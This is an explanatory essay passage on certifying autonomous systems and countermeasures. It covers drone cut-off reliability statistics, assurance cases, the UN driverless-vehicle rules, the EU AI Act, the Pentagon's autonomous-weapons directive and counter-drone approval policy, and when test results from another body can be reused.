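The certificate limits ground speed because a tailwind can carry the drone onto the motorway even when the cut-off reacts on time. It gives the number of trials so a buyer can recalculate the confidence. It should also make clear that the entry on forced landings is weaker evidence than the others, because that entry depends on a map of where people are likely to be.

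One missed activation is reason to suspend the certificate, even though the cut-off is allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands, because a miss would suggest that the certificate is wrong. A depot with 100 flights a day and one stray in 10,000 flights has only three or four strays a year. If the cut-off were as reliable as certified, the chance of a missed activation in a year would be below 0.4%.

Who signs a certificate also affects how far it can be trusted. European governments approve each type of car before anyone can sell it. American manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and the regulator checks afterwards. Military services mostly approve their own equipment. A developer knows the system best but has the most to gain from a pass. An outside signature adds the most when a failure would hurt people who never chose to use the product, such as those who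 live under a drone's route.

### Pass marks, assurance cases and approval by task

The simplest way to certify a countermeasure is to set a fixed pass mark, such as the 0.999 reliability that US regulators require of some rocket safety systems. Every applicant faces the same requirement, and an inspector can check the result without much judgement. But a pass mark covers only what the test measures. Cruise's car would have passed a test of how quickly it responded to a collision, but that test would not have checked whether the response was safe.

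An assurance case, which road-vehicle engineers usually call a safety case, is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The best-known standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL published in 2020. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise accident, led the drafting. UL 4600 lists hazards and failures for developers to consider, requires an independent assessment, and calls for developers to keep measuring whether their claims hold after the system is fielded. It does not set a minimum number of test miles or a pass mark.

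For the parcel drone, the main claim might be that the depot can use the cut-off over farmland. Five claims could support it: the cut-off acts when the drone strays, acts in time, brings the drone down safely, rarely acts when the drone has not strayed, and shares no likely cause of failure with the navigation. The developer would attach evidence to each, such as the staged strays for the first and fault injection for the last. An assessor would look for ways the evidence could be sound and the claim still false. For example, the cut-off may have passed all 2,995 staged strays on a range without a lake, so the tests would not show whether it works near one.

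A case built on several well-supported claims can still be fairly weak. If each of the five claims has 95% confidence, the confidence that all of them hold could be as low as 75%. Raising that minimum to 95% requires 99% confidence in each claim, which increases the number of strays needed to support a reliability of 0.999 from 2,995 to 4,603.

The main weakness of an assurance case is that the people who write it usually want to find the system safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an independent review by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. A pass mark might also have missed it, but the safety case gave people the false impression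 that someone had checked.

Certifying task by task, an approach in the Pentagon's guidebook on autonomous systems, limits how much each decision has to cover. An authority might first approve a drone for crossing empty fields, then for crossing a road, and only later for landing in a garden. Each approval needs evidence for that task alone, and a failure in one task need not ground the drone for the others. But the tasks can interact. A drone that safely crosses roads and lands in gardens may still be dangerous if it has to abandon a landing beside a road.

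Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose a detailed scheme for approving robots in places such as hospitals and care homes. Each approval covers one robot, one type of task and one site. It starts as provisional, and the robot earns full status through supervised work. A minor injury or near miss suspends the approval automatically, and evidence from an institution does not count towards approval in a private home. This is a sensible way to keep a certificate from covering more than its evidence supports. Eide and Holt work for Wybe Labs, a start-up that developed two of the scheme's three parts, and they say the scheme still needs testing.

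A threshold can easily look stricter than it is. In one example, a robot must complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which permits one intervention in 400 hours. At 95% confidence, that result shows only that the true rate is below about 1.2 per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit. Showing with the same confidence that the robot meets the limit would take about 1,200 hours without any intervention.

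The scheme also requires a robot that encounters a problem to secure what it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the person responsible and wait. That order suits a robot blocking a corridor, but after a collision the robot could repeat Cruise's mistake by moving before anyone had checked whether a person was underneath.

The three methods work best together. An assurance case for one task can contain pass marks for the properties testers can measure, and an argument for the rest. Pass marks make it harder for the people writing the case to explain away a bad result, and the argument shows why those particular measurements matter.

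### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

The United Nations has chosen the assurance case for road vehicles. Its vehicle-regulation forum, WP.29, adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, says the draft took about ten years and contrasts the draft's approach with a single fixed performance measure.

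There are two legal texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. These countries generally recognise one another's approvals. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. Those countries have to write its content into their own law before it binds any manufacturer. Sandhu and colleagues expect Canada to update its standards in the coming years.

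Under the rules, a manufacturer has to support its safety case in several ways:

- An audit examines the company's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and controlling hazards from design to retirement.
- Simulation covers many situations, and the manufacturer has to show that the simulator is credible.
- Track tests put the real vehicle into chosen situations, including ones too dangerous for public roads.
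- Road tests expose it to traffic that nobody has arranged.
- Reports from service record what happens after approval.

Each method can catch problems that another misses. Track tests can show that a simulator gets braking distances wrong, and road tests can turn up situations that nobody thought to simulate. The audit checks whether the company would notice such problems and act on them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and in-service reports than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

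The overall standard is that the system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This standard is easy to understand but hard to measure. Exponent and Koopman disagreed about how well Cruise's car had driven before it hit the pedestrian, and two approval authorities could disagree in the same way.

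In-service reports are also only as reliable as the company that writes them, as Cruise's false report to its regulator showed. Authorities therefore need to check these reports against another source, such as police records or the car's raw data.

The date Regulation No. 185 takes effect is less certain. Autonomous Vehicle International reported after the vote that the regulation would enter into force in about a month. But the treaty behind these regulations gives countries six months to object after they receive formal notice, and earlier regulations adopted in June have usually taken effect the following January, so early 2027 seems more likely. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning and says they do not definitively validate the technology.

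### The EU AI Act and software agents

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, sets rules on robustness and fail-safes for AI it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires developers to test against measures and probability thresholds set in advance. Article 14 requires that, where appropriate, a person be able to stop the system in a safe state. Article 15 requires resistance to errors, faults and attacks, including corrupted training data and inputs designed to fool a model. It names backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness, but does not require them in every system.

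The Act also limits how long a certificate lasts when an outside body has to assess the system. The maximum is five years for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, and four years for the other high-risk uses that the Act lists. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. These time limits suit gradual wear better than attacks, which can make a test result out of date within weeks.

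Most of these articles do not apply directly to the main examples here. Cars and drones have their own EU safety laws, and the Act mostly relies on later rules under those laws to take its requirements into account. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, but it covers AI used as a safety component in, for example, road-traffic management or electricity supply.

The Act gives no figure for how robust a system must be. The European Commission asked CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, to turn the requirements into standards that engineers can check systems against, but the two bodies missed the original 2025 deadline. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system.

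Much less exists for software agents. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety research, says that ways of governing agents are only beginning to emerge (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It sets out ten principles, including testing before deployment, resistance to attack, assurance at run time and the ability to interrupt an agent. Some of the practices behind these principles are much more mature than others, and methods for groups of interacting agents are still being researched. The principles would make reasonable headings for an agent's certificate, but they do not define what result would be good enough.

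Companies can already obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An auditor examines how the company assigns responsibility and handles risk. The certificate covers those procedures and gives no failure rate for any agent. A buyer who wants to know how well an agent resists prompt injection still needs a red-team test of that agent, with its own tools and permissions.

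Evidence on how many autonomous systems have any certificate is old and limited. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports that 24% of the systems respondents described had gone through certification. Only 41 people answered that question, so even if they had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 39%. They were volunteers, and some may have worked on model-based software without autonomous functions. The survey ran from April to June 2019, before most of the current standards existed. Some respondents also counted certification to their own organisation's internal standard.

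### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main US military policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or get its operator's input before continuing. The directive does not define "sufficient confidence" numerically, but it makes a senior official responsible for work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

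Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This is a good list of changes for any certificate to consider because it includes changes in the world around the weapon, which an engineer who only compares software versions would miss.

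Much counter-drone equipment does not need the senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects such as drones and not people. It also exempts autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, and this would include many jammers. Exempt systems still need testing and ordinary approval. The directive does not apply to unarmed systems.

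On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no revision appears to have been published by early December, and the 2023 text remains the latest available.

Congress may write some of the policy into law. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by two Democratic senators, would make each approval valid for three years and extend it to any "substantially similar variant". A fixed expiry date would be better than an open-ended approval. But a weapon with monthly software updates would go through 36 versions in that time, each similar to the last, and the final version might have little in common with the one tested. The bill would reduce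 this risk by requiring tests after changes and monitoring in service. Comparing every new version with the last fully tested one would be safer still.

Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee added text based largely on this bill to its draft of the annual defence act. The committee's version would also create a store of data on failures and near misses. The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that lawmakers were still negotiating the act in early December.

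The Senate text would make the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adversaries who adapt. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress passed both, the office would have to do this additional work with far fewer people and ranges.

A certificate that lapses when its conditions are no longer met is of little use if nobody is responsible for noticing. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after fielding, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an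 early stage.

### The September memorandum on counter-drone approvals

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to get counter-drone equipment into use faster. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that approvers must treat delay as an operational risk and that commanders must weigh it alongside the risk of using the equipment.

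Four of its rules affect what testers have to do:

- If another service or federal agency has already cleared the same component, configuration, use or test result, approvers must use its documents to speed up their own decision.
- If tests suggest a low or manageable risk, approvers will grant interim, conditional or time-limited approval while the longer paperwork continues.
- Services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
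- The counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved ways to reduce risk.

ExecutiveGov also lists administrative measures: a ten-day target for legal reviews, a single process for connecting equipment to military networks, and quicker access to radio frequencies. An approver who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to JIATF-401. If an approver does not answer within 30 days, the applicant must tell Hegseth's office.

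The Pentagon's announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, says the memorandum does not change the rules on using counter-drone equipment or authorise anyone to compromise public safety. The incentives still favour approval, because a refusal brings paperwork and attention from senior officials. Requiring a signed statement of the remaining risk with each interim approval would reduce that imbalance.

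Hegseth's corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, removes references to a deputy general counsel for unmanned-systems programmes, including a line about that lawyer's help in coordinating a fielding review (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Completed legal reviews now go through JIATF-401's legal adviser. The reported corrections do not alter the rules on test data, interim approval or repeated safety reviews.

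### Whether faster approval makes people safer

Supporters of faster approval point out that a base without a working counter-drone system is already at risk. A fact sheet on an earlier policy, the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, says that about ten older memoranda had become inadequate to the threat. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports a surge in unauthorised flights over military bases and other sensitive sites. An FBI official told reporters that the government was planning for drones carrying explosive, biological or chemical loads, and for otherwise harmless ones that could start a stampede at a large event. On this view, waiting for perfect evidence is also dangerous, though it is harder to trace the resulting casualties to the approver's decision.

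Critics reply that compressed testing moves the risk to operators and bystanders. In a letter about the revision of Directive 3000.09, Gallego (2026), a US senator and former Marine, warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on friendly forces and harm to civilians. An adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident, hoping that the host country would then expel American forces. The letter concerns autonomous weapons in general, and its argument is strongest for those that can kill. But a jammer can also endanger bystanders, such as passengers in an aircraft that loses its satellite position.

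In an invented example, a base has a 2% chance each month of a harmful drone attack, and new equipment would stop 80% of attacks. Three more months of testing would let through an average of 0.048 harmful attacks that the equipment would have stopped. But there is also a 10% chance that the equipment has a fault that those tests would find. In service, the fault would have a 10% chance each month of hurting a bystander until someone noticed it.

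| Situation | Average harms from waiting three months | Average harms from fielding now |
|---|---|---|
| Fault goes unnoticed for 12 months | 0.048 | 0.12 |
| The same, with attacks ten times as frequent | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Fault noticed after two months | 0.048 | 0.02 |

Waiting is better in the first case and worse in the other two. Interim approval is therefore easiest to defend where attacks are frequent or where someone is watching closely enough to catch a fault early. The approval should specify who collects the reports, when it ends, and what result would end it sooner. However, the calculation treats all harms alike, and when a fault could lead to the loss of an airliner, noticing it after the first accident is too late.

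Much of the delay that Hegseth wants to remove has little to do with testing. Leaving a request for a radio frequency in an inbox for two months produces no evidence about safety, so handling it faster does no harm. The dispute is about the rules on reused results, interim approval and repeated reviews, because these can reduce what testers learn before fielding.

In November, five federal departments signed an agreement on testing and using counter-drone technology in the United States. The FAA will quickly assess the risk of proposed systems, supply data on unsafe conditions and recommend ways to reduce the danger. It can also restrict airspace, which protects aircraft by keeping them away from the equipment but does not make the equipment safer. Hegseth said the military had shown on the southern border that it could use lasers quickly and safely alongside civil aviation. The agencies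 have not published the agreement, so outsiders cannot check how much time the FAA will have or what happens if it objects.

### When to reuse another body's results

Repeating a test that another service has already done well wastes time that testers could spend on something new. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors shared, validated simulation tools so that each programme does not build its own. Reuse can shorten testing, and can also improve it if testers use the time saved to examine what differs from earlier tests.

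Engineers reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4 for Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, but nobody tested it with the new rocket's flight path. On its first flight, in 1996, Ariane 5 built up sideways speed faster than Ariane 4 had, which produced a number too large for part of the program to store. The main and backup units ran the same software, and both shut down. The rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch.

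A similar problem could arise if the Army tests a jammer at a desert base 8 kilometres from the nearest flight path and finds no interference with aircraft. Suppose the Air Force then wants to use the same jammer, with the same settings, to protect a base 3 kilometres from an airport approach. If the jammer can disturb an aircraft's receiver at 5 kilometres, it would endanger aircraft near the Air Force base even though the Army's result was correct. An approver who defined the use as "protecting a base" would find no material change. The definition of a use therefore has to include the site, or at least the distance to whatever the equipment might harm.

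The Air Force could still reuse much of the Army's work:

| Army result | Can the Air Force reuse it? |
|---|---|
| The jammer's electronics survive heat and vibration | Yes, if its own conditions are no harsher |
| The jammer stops a particular model of drone at 1 km | Yes, if the drone's software is unchanged and nothing blocks the signal |
| Radar detects the drone at 2 km | Only as a starting point, since buildings and trees reduce the range |
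| No interference with aircraft | No, because the flight path is closer |
| No successful attack by a red team | Only if the result is recent and the threat is the same |

The Air Force also needs the Army's raw data and a list of its failures. A summary that reports 299 successes may leave out 20 runs cancelled because of strong wind. The Army's testers should also have had no reason to want a pass, because any bias in their results will carry over into the Air Force's decision.

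A short test at the new base can then check whether the Army's result holds there. Suppose the Army saw 299 successes in a row, which supports a reliability of at least 99%. If the jammer is only 95% reliable at the new base, 59 runs there have about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. A failure would give the Air Force reason to investigate before relying on the Army's figure. It would not prove the figure wrong at that base, because even a 99% reliable jammer has about a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 runs.

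Many developers seem to skip such checks. In the 2019 survey by Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues, only 19% of 33 respondents said they had specifically verified the software and other material they reused. A quarter of 32 respondents reported faults caused by reuse, such as conflicting versions and unintended effects of adapting old code. The samples were small and made up of volunteers, and the findings concern reused software more than reused test results. But the same faults could invalidate a certificate carried over from another system, because a component that passed in one system may behave differently alongside new software.

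Sharing test results also spreads mistakes. If six bases rely on one interference test and the testers connected an antenna wrongly, all six have the same undetected problem. JIATF-401's shared store could make such an error easier to correct if it records which approvals depend on which test. The task force could then suspend all six approvals the same day someone finds the error.
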